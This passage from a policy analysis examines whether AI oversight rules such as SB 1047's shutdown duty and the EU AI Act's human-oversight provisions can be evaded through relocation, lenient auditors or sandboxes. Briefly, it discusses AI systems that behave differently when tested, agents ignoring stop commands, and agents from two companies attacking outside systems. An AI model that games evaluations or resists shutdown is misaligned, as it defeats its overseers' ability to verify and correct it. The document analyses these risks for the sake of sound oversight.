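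OpenAI does not seem to be preparing to leave Europe either. In August 2026 it announced that it would start selling advertising in 31 European countries (OpenAI, *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe*, 2026).

### Who signed the code of practice

In July 2025, the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice to help companies meet the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models, which began that August. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French company Mistral signed it. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

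The code has little to do with human oversight of individual systems. According to *Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026), its safety chapter requires companies to estimate how likely and how severe any large-scale harm from a model would be, and to give independent evaluators free access to the model. A company that finds the risk unacceptable must keep the model off the market or withdraw it until it has reduced the risk. None of the measures the paper describes gives users an override or requires anyone to supervise an agent at work.

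Meta refused to sign the code, but it has the same legal duties under the Act as its rivals and must show in some other way that it meets them. It kept operating in the EU after refusing, so Kyrychenko and colleagues overstate the code's force when they write that foreign companies must comply with all of it to sell there.

Their argument about copyright is stronger. In their example, an American company that trains its model on a pirate website run from Ukraine can't sell its services in the EU. If European regulators enforce the copyright duty that way, a company gains nothing by moving its training to a country with weak copyright law. An oversight duty could work similarly if access to the European market depended on how a company had tested its model.

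A signature is weak evidence of compliance, though. The Commission couldn't fine the makers of general-purpose models until August 2026, so signing in 2025 carried little immediate risk. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had also published safety frameworks before the code existed, which probably made its safety chapter easy for them to accept.

### Headquarters and training sites

In March 2026, United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage* warned that developers who find safety audits too burdensome "might move development" to countries with fewer restrictions. That is plausible, but the article doesn't name a company that has done it.

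Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have all kept their headquarters in California since SB 53, the state's disclosure law for large AI developers, took effect in January 2026. This is weak evidence that regulation doesn't drive companies away, because disclosure costs them little and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. A company that moved to Texas would probably have to make the same disclosures, since the law's definition of a developer doesn't mention where the company is based. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, is also mainly about disclosure and had not taken effect a year later.

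A departure from California wouldn't necessarily be a response to AI law either. When Elon Musk said in 2024 that he would move the headquarters of SpaceX and X to Texas, he cited a state law about schools and transgender pupils.

The location of data centres is even weaker evidence that companies move to avoid regulation. OpenAI's partners were already building its large site in Abilene, Texas, before California passed SB 53, as were xAI in Memphis and Amazon, for Anthropic, in Indiana. Developers choose sites largely for land and electricity. Engineers in San Francisco can start a training run on computers in Texas, so a California law that covered only training done within the state might not apply to that run.

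Companies also plan data centres in places with strict rules. Norway, for example, adopts most of the EU's market rules as a member of the EEA. OpenAI announced in *Introducing Stargate Norway* that it would be one of the first customers of a Norwegian site meant to have 100,000 Nvidia chips by the end of 2026. The announcement cites hydropower, cheap energy and a cool climate. This is only a plan, but it suggests that cheap power can matter more than regulation in choosing a site.

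None of this rules out smaller moves. A developer could keep its headquarters in San Francisco and run its riskiest agent tests from a foreign office without announcing it, much as Amazon tested drones in Canada. Outsiders might not notice, because companies don't routinely publish where they run their tests.

Companies that buy AI can move too. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* points out that manufacturers could shift production to countries with looser rules for autonomous machinery if the AI Act proved too burdensome. They would then escape the Act's duties on users.

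### What the GDPR did to apps and investment

The GDPR is the closest precedent whose effects have been measured well. It took effect in May 2018 and, like the AI Act, covers foreign companies that serve people in the EU.

Rebecca Janßen and colleagues (2022) studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store between 2016 and 2019. They found that the GDPR led about a third of available apps to exit, and that the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. This is evidence of companies withdrawing products rather than relocating. Comparisons over time can pick up other changes in the store, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain, but a fall that large is hard to dismiss.

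Venture capital investment in the EU also fell relative to the United States after the GDPR took effect in May 2018. An early version of a study by Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman found that the number of EU deals per week fell by 17.6% relative to American ones, and the average amount raised per deal fell by 39.6%. These are short-run effects, and some investors may only have been waiting to see how strictly regulators would enforce the law.

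The GDPR also changed websites that it didn't cover, as in the Brussels effect. Christian Peukert and colleagues (2022) found that these websites, too, cut their use of outside technology suppliers, such as advertising and analytics companies. Google, the largest supplier, lost less of this business than its competitors and gained market share.

There is some evidence that regulation affects AI development. Carl Benedikt Frey and colleagues (2024) found that companies that did a lot of business in the EU shifted towards AI inventions that relied less on personal data, though their overall AI patenting may have slowed. If oversight duties had a similar effect, companies might work harder to make supervision cheaper.

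These percentages are a poor guide to the effects of the AI Act's oversight duties. The GDPR reached nearly every business that held customer data, including hobbyists whose apps earned almost nothing. Article 14 applies only to high-risk systems, and a company that sells hiring software has more revenue to lose by leaving Europe than those hobbyists did. The pattern may still carry over, with small sellers that earn little in Europe withdrawing first and the large ones that stay facing fewer competitors.

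### A forecast from 2022

While the AI Act was still a draft, Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung estimated in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* that 5% to 15% of the EU's AI market would count as high-risk. They expected companies to adopt some of the Act's requirements worldwide. They thought this particularly likely for medical devices, because manufacturers usually sell one product globally and would have to repeat expensive safety studies for a second version. They thought it less likely for credit scoring, where companies already build separate products for different countries, and were unsure about tools for hiring and managing workers.

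Siegmann and Anderljung also considered which duties would spread. Their summary lists risk management, record-keeping, transparency, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity as the most likely, but does not include human oversight.

Nobody can check most of Siegmann and Anderljung's forecast yet, since the high-risk duties haven't started. The part about general-purpose models is easier to assess. They thought that large companies might apply EU requirements to such models everywhere, and most of the large Western developers did accept the code of practice. But several of those developers already had safety frameworks, so it is harder to say that the EU caused any change outside Europe.

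They also foresaw that model makers could limit their exposure by forbidding high-risk uses. OpenAI's rules for GPT-3 already barred customers from using it to help decide who was eligible for credit, jobs or housing. A ban like this can be a sincere precaution. But if a company doesn't enforce it, customers can keep using the model to screen job applicants while its maker denies that the model was ever meant for that. The maker would then have, in a sense, reclassified the model by changing its terms of service.

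Siegmann and Anderljung expected a duty to spread more easily if it required "early forking", a change to something fundamental such as how a company trains its model. Disclosing that a chatbot is a machine doesn't require such a change, because a website can use visitors' internet addresses to decide who sees the notice.

OpenAI didn't have to train a different model for its European exclusions either. It can turn Computer History or dots off by country and plan, and it could presumably do the same with an approval step.

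## Does the threat of relocation weaken rules before anyone moves?

A company can weaken a rule without moving anything if legislators believe it might leave. Suppose a state expects a shutdown requirement for AI to be worth 100 to its residents, and expects to lose 1,000 in jobs and taxes if its AI companies go. The requirement is worth passing only if the chance that they leave is below 10%. If the real chance is 2%, but the companies use warnings to persuade legislators that it is 15%, the legislators will drop a worthwhile law.

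A study of relocation would find nothing in this case, because nobody moved. The laws that pass may also be the ones that companies never minded much, which would make the record of relocation look more reassuring than it should. Levinson and Taylor similarly worried that governments may save the strictest pollution rules for industries that can't leave.

When a law is weakened after companies threaten to leave, that is only weak evidence that the threat worked, because companies usually raise several objections at once. Better evidence would be a private record of officials saying they weakened the law to keep companies from leaving, or an amendment that helped only the companies able to leave. If the same government later adopts the same duty once legislators have dealt with the other objections, and companies can leave as easily as before, the threat probably wasn't decisive the first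 time.

### SB 1047 and its shutdown duty

California's SB 1047, introduced in February 2024 by Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, is the best-documented case. The final text, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered models that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and over $100 million of computing power to train, along with expensive modifications of those models. Before training began, the bill required the developer to be able to promptly carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training, the model and any copies or modified versions, as long as the developer controlled them. The developer also had to describe in detail when it would shut a model down and consider whether doing so could disrupt critical infrastructure.

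The wording about control mattered a great deal to people who publish or use open models, because a developer can't switch off a copy on someone else's computer. In June, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) assured them that the duty covered only models that developers controlled. But the definition in the committee's summary applied that limit only to "derivatives", not to "a covered model". Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups, pointed this out to Wiener in August.

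The firm had found a real drafting problem unrelated to relocation, though perhaps a smaller one than it claimed. The bill counted an unmodified copy as a derivative, so the limit arguably protected downloaded copies already. The final text settled the question by adding "controlled by a developer" to the part about the model itself.

Other objections to the kill switch were harder to fix. Andreessen Horowitz warned that hackers could exploit one. It also argued that developers couldn't know before training whether a model would be covered. That is less convincing, because a company should know when it is about to spend $100 million on computing power. Zoe Lofgren, a Democrat who represents part of Silicon Valley in Congress, wrote in a letter from the House Science Committee (2024) that no entrepreneur would build a product on a model whose developer could "pull the plug at any time". But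 customers of a hosted model already take that risk, because its owner can cut off their access. Lofgren's point was stronger for downloaded models, which the final text did not cover.

### Who said they would leave?

Several opponents predicted that the bill would drive AI work out of California. Andreessen Horowitz thought developers would probably build their products elsewhere. Lofgren saw a "real risk" that companies would incorporate elsewhere or not release their models in the state. OpenAI (2024) quoted her two weeks later and added that engineers and entrepreneurs would leave. Meta said the bill threatened to make the state unfavourable for developing and deploying AI, according to ThePrint.

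OpenAI didn't say in its letter that it would itself leave, or what it would move. Amazon had been more specific in its 2014 letter to the FAA, where it named the drone testing it would expand abroad. Incorporating elsewhere would have meant little, since many Californian technology companies were already incorporated in Delaware.

The predictions also relied on much the same evidence. Lofgren and Andreessen Horowitz both cited Meta's decision to withhold models from the EU, and the firm also cited Apple's delay in releasing products there. Both companies kept products out of a market because of disputes over privacy and competition law, which is weak evidence of whether a developer would move its laboratory. Andreessen Horowitz also listed companies, such as Tesla and Apple, that had moved their headquarters out of California or built large sites elsewhere, but they had done so years before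 the bill.

Wiener called the prediction a "tired argument", according to Fortune (2024), because the bill would apply to any company that offered its services to Californians. If he was right, the bill was a market-access rule, and a company couldn't avoid it by moving. Andreessen Horowitz replied in a letter that the bill didn't require a developer to have any connection with California, and that courts presume a state's law stops at its borders, so a developer could escape by moving out. In the same letter, it argued that the bill unconstitutionally burdened commerce between states. A lawyer can make both arguments in the alternative, but they are in tension, because a law that companies could avoid by moving to another state would burden that state fairly lightly.

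The legislature could have weakened the threat of relocation by stating in the bill that it covered any model offered in California, wherever the developer was based. The final definition of a developer still didn't mention California.

### What the legislature gave up

Wiener instead reduced the cost of complying. Los Angeles Times' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024) described the August amendments as an attempt to make the bill more palatable to the industry. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at one of the groups sponsoring the bill, listed them. According to Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, the main concessions were these:

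- The state would no longer create a Frontier Model Division to oversee developers.
- Developers would no longer have to certify compliance under penalty of perjury.
- The attorney general could seek civil penalties only if a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety.
- The bill no longer named shutdown or deletion of a model among the orders a court could make.
- Developers had to take "reasonable care" against catastrophic harm, instead of giving "reasonable assurance" that they had prevented it.
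- Anyone who spent less than $10 million modifying an existing model would have no duties as a developer.

The third concession probably weakened oversight most. A developer that trained a model without a working shutdown mechanism would face no civil penalty until something had gone wrong or was about to. But the bill still required the mechanism, and a few amendments made the bill stricter by requiring developers to publish their safety protocols and allowing penalties for auditors who knowingly misrepresented their findings.

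These changes closely match particular complaints. Andreessen Horowitz had objected to the perjury clause, the power to order a shutdown and the lack of a cost threshold for modified models. None of the concessions applied only to companies that could leave, so it is hard to attribute any one of them to the threat of departure, though that threat may have made Wiener more willing to compromise overall. Calvin presented the amendments as a response to people who wanted to protect California's "thriving and competitive AI ecosystem".

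Anthropic (2024) had asked for changes and got many of them. It told Governor Newsom that the new bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it said it wasn't certain. Most other opponents weren't satisfied. CCIA (2024), part of a business coalition, asked for a veto in September and still objected to the kill switch. It compared the bill to holding an engine's designer responsible for any dangerous car someone later built with it. According to Bustamante, the Senate approved the original bill 32 to 1 in May and the weaker one 30 to 9 in August.

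### Why did Newsom veto it?

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In his veto message, he objected that the bill selected models by cost and computing power, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous (Newsom, 2024). He also objected that it ignored how people would use a model and so applied strict standards to even a large model's most basic functions. He added that the bill wasn't based on enough evidence. He didn't mention the shutdown duty or the possibility that companies would leave.

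Newsom even rejected one of the companies' main arguments. OpenAI had insisted that Congress should regulate the most advanced models, but he wrote that a "California-only approach may well be warranted".

Still, Newsom began the message by noting that California had 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. He had spoken more openly at a conference twelve days before the veto: "We dominate this space, and I don't want to lose that," according to Bloomberg's *Newsom Says He's Concerned About Chilling Effect of AI Bill* (2024). Covington & Burling, a law firm, reports that he was worried about a chilling effect "particularly in the open source community". California could lose its lead in that way without any company leaving, if developers stopped publishing models or founders started fewer companies.

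In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz didn't believe Newsom's complaint about small models, because a bill that covered more of them would have been even more likely to be vetoed. Newsom's decision to sign SB 53 in 2025 supports this, since that law also selects developers by size, using computing power and revenue. SB 53 differs from SB 1047 mainly in what it requires, which is mostly disclosure. The burden of SB 1047's duties therefore seems to have mattered more to him than how the bill chose companies.

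His complaint about evidence is more credible. After the veto, he convened a working group on advanced models, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). In September 2026, after AI agents had attacked outside systems, he asked state agencies for proposals that included a kill switch. Companies could leave California about as easily in 2026 as in 2024, but the danger was much easier to demonstrate. He was also about to leave office, so he may have had less to lose from a dispute with the industry.

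The political scientist Thad Kousser gave KQED a more modest explanation. He said that few people in Sacramento could judge the technical warnings, and that officials who heard so many of them may have thought a veto was safer. He was speculating, but the threat in the opening example works the same way. It can succeed even if it is inaccurate, as long as legislators can't tell. Fear of harming the industry probably contributed to the veto, but the public record doesn't show how much of that fear was about relocation.

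### Europe's postponement

In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might leave the EU if it couldn't comply with the AI Act. Within days, he said it had no plans to leave. The EU passed the Act anyway. Two years later, it used the Digital Omnibus to postpone the duties for high-risk systems, including human oversight, by 12 to 16 months.

The European Commission's proposal of November 2025 gave a practical reason. The technical standards and some of the national authorities that would enforce the rules were behind schedule. Companies would have had to design a stop function or an override before knowing what would satisfy a regulator. The European standards bodies had indeed missed their 2025 deadline.

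Competitiveness was another reason, and the Commission said so. The Omnibus was part of a wider programme to reduce the burden of EU rules on business. In July 2025 the heads of dozens of European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, had asked for a two-year pause. The Commission publicly refused, then proposed a somewhat shorter pause four months later.

The original proposal fits the explanation about missing standards fairly well. It would have started the duties six or twelve months after the Commission confirmed that the standards and other support were ready, or on the current dates at the latest. The final law has only fixed dates, which are easier for companies to plan around but delay the duties even if the standards arrive early. The Act also lets the Commission write its own technical specifications when standards are late. That would have taken time too, but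 a government worried only about missing standards might have tried it first.

Missing standards are enough to explain some delay, and pressure for competitiveness probably made a long delay more acceptable. There is less evidence that a threat to relocate caused it. Many of the companies asking for the pause were European manufacturers and banks, which would find it hard to leave, and foreign sellers couldn't avoid a market-access rule by moving either. The duties remain in the law, but if the EU postpones them again after the standards are ready, missing standards will be a much weaker explanation.

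### Overriding the states

Federal politicians have used a different version of the threat, that business will go to China. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the ban's supporters warned that the United States would otherwise lose the AI race. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

President Trump tried again that December by ordering the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. But an executive order can't repeal a state law, and in December 2026 SB 53 was still in force, New York's RAISE Act was due to take effect on 1 January, and California was considering stricter rules. The threat of federal action may still discourage some states, particularly those that can't afford a long lawsuit.

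China also has binding rules on generative AI, which weakens the claim that any American rule gives China an advantage. But those rules mainly control content, and a Chinese developer selling only abroad might avoid them, as well as an American rule that applied only to companies operating in the United States.

### How much of a lead does deregulation buy?

*Mutually Assured Deregulation*, by the law professor Gilad Abiri, argues against the reasoning behind these proposals. He calls it the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country protects itself better by developing AI even slightly faster than by accepting oversight that would make the technology safer. He says this belief depends on three assumptions, all of which he disputes: that deregulation produces a lasting lead, that oversight severely slows development, and that the faster country ends up safer.

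On the first, he cites the fall in the performance gap between American and Chinese systems from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. If rivals can catch up that quickly, a country that drops its safeguards gets a few months' lead but keeps the added danger. Its rivals soon acquire the dangerous capabilities too, so each country's attempt to get ahead leaves all of them less secure.

The best reply is that a short lead may be enough to win. If AI development is a race for a prize, as Armstrong and colleagues and Gan assume, being a month late at the finish can matter more than being a year behind earlier. A small gap makes this worry more serious because even a small delay could change who comes first. The 2% figure is a difference in test scores, which doesn't translate directly into months. It also describes a period that ended in early 2025, so it can't show how long a lead would last now.

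Abiri's claim that investment flows towards regulated markets is less convincing, since venture capital investment in the EU fell relative to the United States after the GDPR. He also argues that environmental standards "created Tesla and BYD". The standards probably helped both carmakers by increasing demand for electric cars, but human oversight rules are quite different because they add a reviewer to an existing product instead of creating demand for a new one.

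Even if a few months' lead could be decisive, that is a reason to oppose an oversight duty only to the extent that the duty slows development. The race argument is a serious objection to requiring people to approve each step of an agent's research. For human oversight, SB 1047 required only a way to shut a model down. Building one should take a small part of a development project that lasts many months, so warnings about losing to China were a poor argument against the kill switch. They applied better to the bill's other duties, such as testing and audits.

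### What the companies asked for in 2026

Companies respond to the same pressure in their own policies. In February 2026 Anthropic removed its pledge to pause development unilaterally if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause when it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In September *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for others. That month, Reuters reported that OpenAI wanted mandatory national safety rules.

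This is roughly what the payoff table for two competing companies predicts. Anthropic made a unilateral commitment to host evaluators but asked for coordination on slowing down, which would burden a company more.

A less flattering explanation is that large companies want rules that they can bear and smaller ones can't, or a mild national law in place of stricter state ones. Andreessen Horowitz warned in 2024 that certification would favour companies with "armies of lawyers" over start-ups, though it invests in start-ups and so had an interest in making that case. By contrast, OpenAI's *Letter to Governor Newsom on harmonized regulation* argued that consistent federal guidelines would level the playing field for start-ups. That is plausible, because a small company can't easily follow many different state laws, but it doesn't establish how demanding the federal guidelines should be.

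OpenAI's conduct in 2024 fits the second explanation better. SB 1047 exempted cheaper models and, according to Wiener, would have bound OpenAI's large rivals on the same terms. OpenAI opposed it while endorsing three federal bills, which it described as supporting a federal safety institute, access to research resources and education. None of those measures would have required OpenAI to do anything. OpenAI may sincerely have feared conflicting state laws, but it called for a common rule without backing one that would have constrained it much.

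Anthropic's record is more mixed. It cautiously supported SB 1047 when OpenAI and Meta opposed it, but only after the legislature had accepted many of Anthropic's proposed amendments. Its 2026 position could reflect a sincere wish for a level playing field, a wish to avoid falling behind competitors, or both.

The calls for regulation in September 2026 came after agents from both companies had attacked outside systems, so the companies had new reasons to fear an accident and to repair their reputations. Supporting regulation in general commits them to little. Their support would be stronger evidence if it were for a specific bill that required a precaution they don't already take, had penalties large enough to matter and left the states free to go further.

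## How could an oversight mandate be made harder to avoid?

A market-access rule stops a company from escaping an oversight duty by moving its headquarters. But the company can still test its systems abroad, sell an unsupervised version in other countries, or hire a nominal reviewer at home. Governments could close some of these gaps by certifying one another's rules, licensing private inspectors, regulating the companies that host and use AI, or testing how well oversight works instead of requiring a person to be present.

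### Certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an international organisation that would certify countries, not companies. It would develop minimum standards with national regulators, then check whether each country had put them into law and could enforce them. Members would ban imports of products whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries. They could also refuse to export specialised AI chips to those countries.

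The ban would mainly stop developers from relocating to avoid the mandate. A developer that moved its riskiest tests to an uncertified country could lose its customers in every member country, even if the finished product had a working stop button. The ban would also cover AI built into other goods, unlike the EU's carbon border charge, which does not cover most finished products.

The organisation couldn't punish anyone, so its members would have to enforce the standards through their own trade laws. Aviation already works this way. A United Nations agency audits how well each country supervises its airlines, and the FAA can ban a country's airlines from the United States if that supervision falls short. China and the EU have related policies. Port inspections put similar pressure on the countries where ships are registered.

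Turning away cheap imports is costly, so each member might prefer to leave enforcement to the others. Trager and colleagues suggest making the trade restrictions a condition of certification, so that a country that kept importing banned products would lose its own certificate. They cite a study that found treaties much more likely to achieve their aims when they involve trade, though governments may agree to trade penalties only where they already agree on the goal.

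This condition strengthens the system while large markets belong to it but makes it more fragile if one leaves. Suppose membership costs a country $3 billion a year and gives it access to markets worth $5 billion. If a member providing $3 billion of that access leaves, the remaining access is worth only $2 billion, so the country would be better off leaving too. Its departure then makes membership less valuable for the remaining members. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that losing a few key markets could start such a cascade.

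The countries with the largest markets have the most reason to stay out. The United States and China have many customers at home and their own leading developers, so exclusion would hurt them less than it would hurt a small exporter. They might also fear that rivals would use the monitoring to learn their companies' secrets, as some countries are believed to have done through the International Atomic Energy Agency. The proposal reduces that risk by leaving the inspection of companies to national regulators, but this gives the organisation less direct evidence that those regulators do their job.

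The paperwork could also be expensive. Customs officers can inspect a ship, but they can't easily tell which AI model helped write a piece of software. Smaller countries would need new regulators, although they could ask the organisation to monitor companies for them.

### Licensing private verifiers

*Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020) proposes that governments set the results they want and require AI companies to buy supervision from licensed private regulators. The regulators would compete to find better ways of achieving those results, and governments would supervise them. The proposal differs from self-regulation because governments decide what counts as success.

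A competent private regulator could catch a company that complies only on paper. For example, an outside inspector might have noticed that Knight Capital's trading controls didn't work. Inspectors could also test human reviewers by planting errors.

A company might avoid strict oversight by choosing the most lenient inspector. Suppose two inspectors each charge $1 million to test a shutdown mechanism. One fails a third of the systems it tests and the other fails almost none. If a failed test delays a launch and costs the developer $30 million, the expected cost of hiring the strict inspector is $11 million, compared with little more than $1 million for the lenient one. The strict inspector then has to relax its tests or lose its customers.

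Clark and Hadfield cite credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis as a warning. Banks paid the agencies to rate their mortgage securities and could switch agencies if they disliked the rating. Shipowners can similarly switch classification societies.

California's SB 813 would create a partial version of a regulatory market. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's July analysis of the bill, *SB 813* (2026), a state commission would publish one set of standards for compliance with existing state law and another to recognise systems that go well beyond it. The state would designate auditors with proven expertise as "independent verification organizations", which could assess systems against the higher standards.

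But the July version didn't require anyone to buy an audit, and a company wouldn't become liable just by failing to meet a standard. Under the committee's amendments, an audit would count as evidence in a lawsuit over harm but wouldn't settle the case. A developer that expected to fail could therefore skip the audit. An Illinois bill that passed the legislature in May 2026 is stricter. It would require an independent audit every year for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, although the developer would still hire the auditor. Both OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill.

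Industry groups objected to SB 813 for other reasons. The California Chamber of Commerce doubted that a seven-member commission could know enough about every field that uses AI. TechNet, a trade association, warned of conflicting standards because Ohio and Connecticut were pursuing their own versions. Conflicting standards could also encourage arbitrage, because if the schemes are voluntary, a developer can seek approval from the state with the easiest standards and advertise that approval.

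The most direct remedy for lenient inspection would be for the state to assign auditors. The expert panel behind California's November report, which included Hadfield, recommended considering this. Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told a state hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies, CalMatters reports. Governor Newsom has sped up the implementation of laws that create a register of AI auditors and set standards for them.

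Having the state assign auditors would give up some of the competition that Clark and Hadfield wanted, because an auditor that developed a better test wouldn't attract more clients. The state could restore some of the incentive to improve tests by planting faults in a few systems and giving more work to the auditors that find them. It would also need enough auditors to choose from. In a 2025 letter opposing another bill, business groups called the AI auditing industry "virtually non-existent". They had an interest in saying so, but a state with only three competent auditors for ten large developers would find it hard to dismiss any of them.

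### Regulating hosts and users

A regulator may struggle to fine a developer that has no office or assets in the country, but it can usually enforce the law against the cloud company that runs the developer's model and the business that buys it. A law could forbid both to use a model until its developer had shown that it could shut the model down. For example, an inspector could watch the developer halt an agent mid-task and check that the agent had stopped running commands on other computers. American securities law similarly makes brokers responsible for checking the orders of foreign clients.

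Trager and colleagues describe a stricter form of regulation for cloud companies. Data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips would need a licence, and they couldn't rent computing power to unlicensed AI companies. They would have to account for their chips and report customers that trained advanced models or used them for high-risk purposes.

Governments have begun to regulate remote access to computing power for reasons other than human oversight. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies can rent in foreign data centres, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The aim was to protect the American lead in AI, but enforcing an oversight duty through cloud companies would require similar checks on customers. It is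 too early to know how well those checks work.

Duties on hosts and users would keep developers from avoiding the mandate by relocating, and a duty on users would also cover services that run on foreign servers. A hospital in Lyon, for example, would need proof of a tested shutdown procedure whether the model ran in France or Singapore. Small developers would bear part of the burden, because a cloud company that risks a large fine may accept only developers it already knows, even when an unfamiliar one has a good shutdown procedure.

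Models run on private hardware are harder still to regulate. Running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so anyone who has downloaded or stolen a copy may not need a large data centre. A company that runs one on eight chips in its own office is using less than 1% of the 1,000-chip threshold, and no cloud company can cut it off. Lowering the threshold to eight chips would also bring many universities and ordinary businesses into the licensing system.

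Regulators could still enforce a duty on users against a bank or hospital that runs its own copy of a model, because they already inspect such organisations. The duty would do little to stop a criminal group, and no one could shut down all the copies at once. These duties are therefore better at protecting supervised products from unfair competition than at stopping a dangerous model that has already spread.

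### Testing results instead of requiring a person

Clark and Hadfield describe performance-based regulation as setting the results a company must achieve but not the methods it must use. A law on AI agents might require a company to block 85% of the plainly dangerous commands that an inspector plants. Anthropic's automated check would have narrowly passed such a test, while its paid testers would have failed badly. A nominal reviewer who approved everything would also fail, so a company could no longer comply by hiring one.

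A performance test could also give companies less reason to avoid the mandate. In the earlier example, a company spent 200 on moving abroad to save 300 in oversight costs. If an automated check met the standard at half the cost, moving would save only 150, so the company would stay. Similarly, the FAA's proposed Part 108 would accept approved collision-avoidance technology in place of a person watching each drone.

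The main difficulty is checking the result. An inspector can see whether a reviewer is at a desk, but has to run many trials to find out how often an agent ignores a stop command. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, the inspector needs 299 trials without a failure, and about 30,000 to be equally confident that it is below 1 in 10,000. The developer may also change the model a month later, and the old results might not apply to the new version.

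Companies can also design products to perform better only during tests. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and pollute less during it. An AI company could do something similar, or its system might learn to behave differently during tests without anyone intending it. Inspectors can reduce this risk by secretly testing systems during ordinary use, but that requires access to customers' work and may put customers at risk.

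Some human involvement also has a purpose that an error rate doesn't measure. A person whose loan application was rejected may want to explain their case to someone with the authority to change the decision. So a performance test is a better substitute for a reviewer who checks an agent's file changes than for one who hears appeals.

### Uneven enforcement inside the European Union

Even a market with one law can have many regulators. The EU AI Act requires every member country to take part in at least one regulatory sandbox, a programme in which companies develop or test AI systems for a limited time under a regulator's supervision. If a company follows the agreed plan and the regulator's guidance in good faith, regulators can't fine it for breaking the Act during the test, but it remains liable for harm to others.

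A company might choose the country with the least demanding sandbox. When it finishes, it receives a report on what it did and learned, and regulators must count the report in the company's favour when they assess the finished product. Participation has the same legal effect throughout the EU. Suppose one country's sandbox tests whether tired employees can override a hiring system, while another accepts a written description of the override button. A company could choose the second sandbox and use its report when selling the system in both countries.

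The sandbox doesn't exempt the finished product from Article 14, so regulators could still find a faulty override later. The Act also requires the European Commission to set common rules for sandboxes to prevent fragmentation. These rules can standardise applications and reports, but authorities could still differ in staffing and in how willing they are to be strict with a promising company. A country that wants to attract AI businesses may see a lenient sandbox as an advantage.

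Ireland became the main regulator under European privacy law for many American technology companies because they had their European headquarters there, and critics accused it of slow enforcement. AI sandboxes could have a similar problem. The EU could have a second country's authority retest a random sample of the systems that complete each sandbox and publish the failure rates, much as port inspectors publish detention rates by the ship's flag state. This would cost money and offend some governments, but it would reveal lenient sandboxes.

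Nobody can tell yet whether companies will choose sandboxes this way. The high-risk duties haven't started, so companies have little reason yet to seek an easy way to comply.

### What the United States and China have agreed

An international system that left out the United States or China would not cover some of the world's largest AI developers. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which match closely except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence".

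Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the dialogue to cover how to test advanced models before release and how to keep "human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed not to let AI start major military operations without human involvement. The state-run Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) gives the Chinese account, in which Xi called for AI to remain under human control at all times. That is broader than what Bessent described, but it is Xi's position rather than a joint commitment.

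BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the presidents also agreed to establish minimum guardrails for AI safety. AsiaOne's report of Bessent's remarks doesn't mention this, so the claim needs confirmation.

These reported commitments don't require any company to give its customers a stop button. The military commitment would also be hard to verify, because an officer who approves an AI's recommendation within seconds may not have meaningfully reviewed it.

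The incident channel is closer to civilian oversight, but it was still mostly a plan when the presidents met. Two days earlier, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that there was no public explanation of who would staff it or what would follow an alert. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each country would first need to require its large AI companies to report serious incidents, and that the governments would then have to agree on which were serious enough to share. He suggested that one trigger could be an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country.

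Experts who spoke to VOA didn't expect the talks to cover comprehensive AI governance. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought September's limited results might be close to the most the relationship could support. He said China is near enough to the American lead to believe it can catch up, which gives both countries a reason to avoid commitments that might slow them down.

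Reporting rules for the channel could still support an oversight mandate, since a regulator that never hears about failed shutdowns can't tell which companies need better controls. But the rules would do little to equalise costs, because a company that pays human reviewers and a rival that doesn't could both report every accident.
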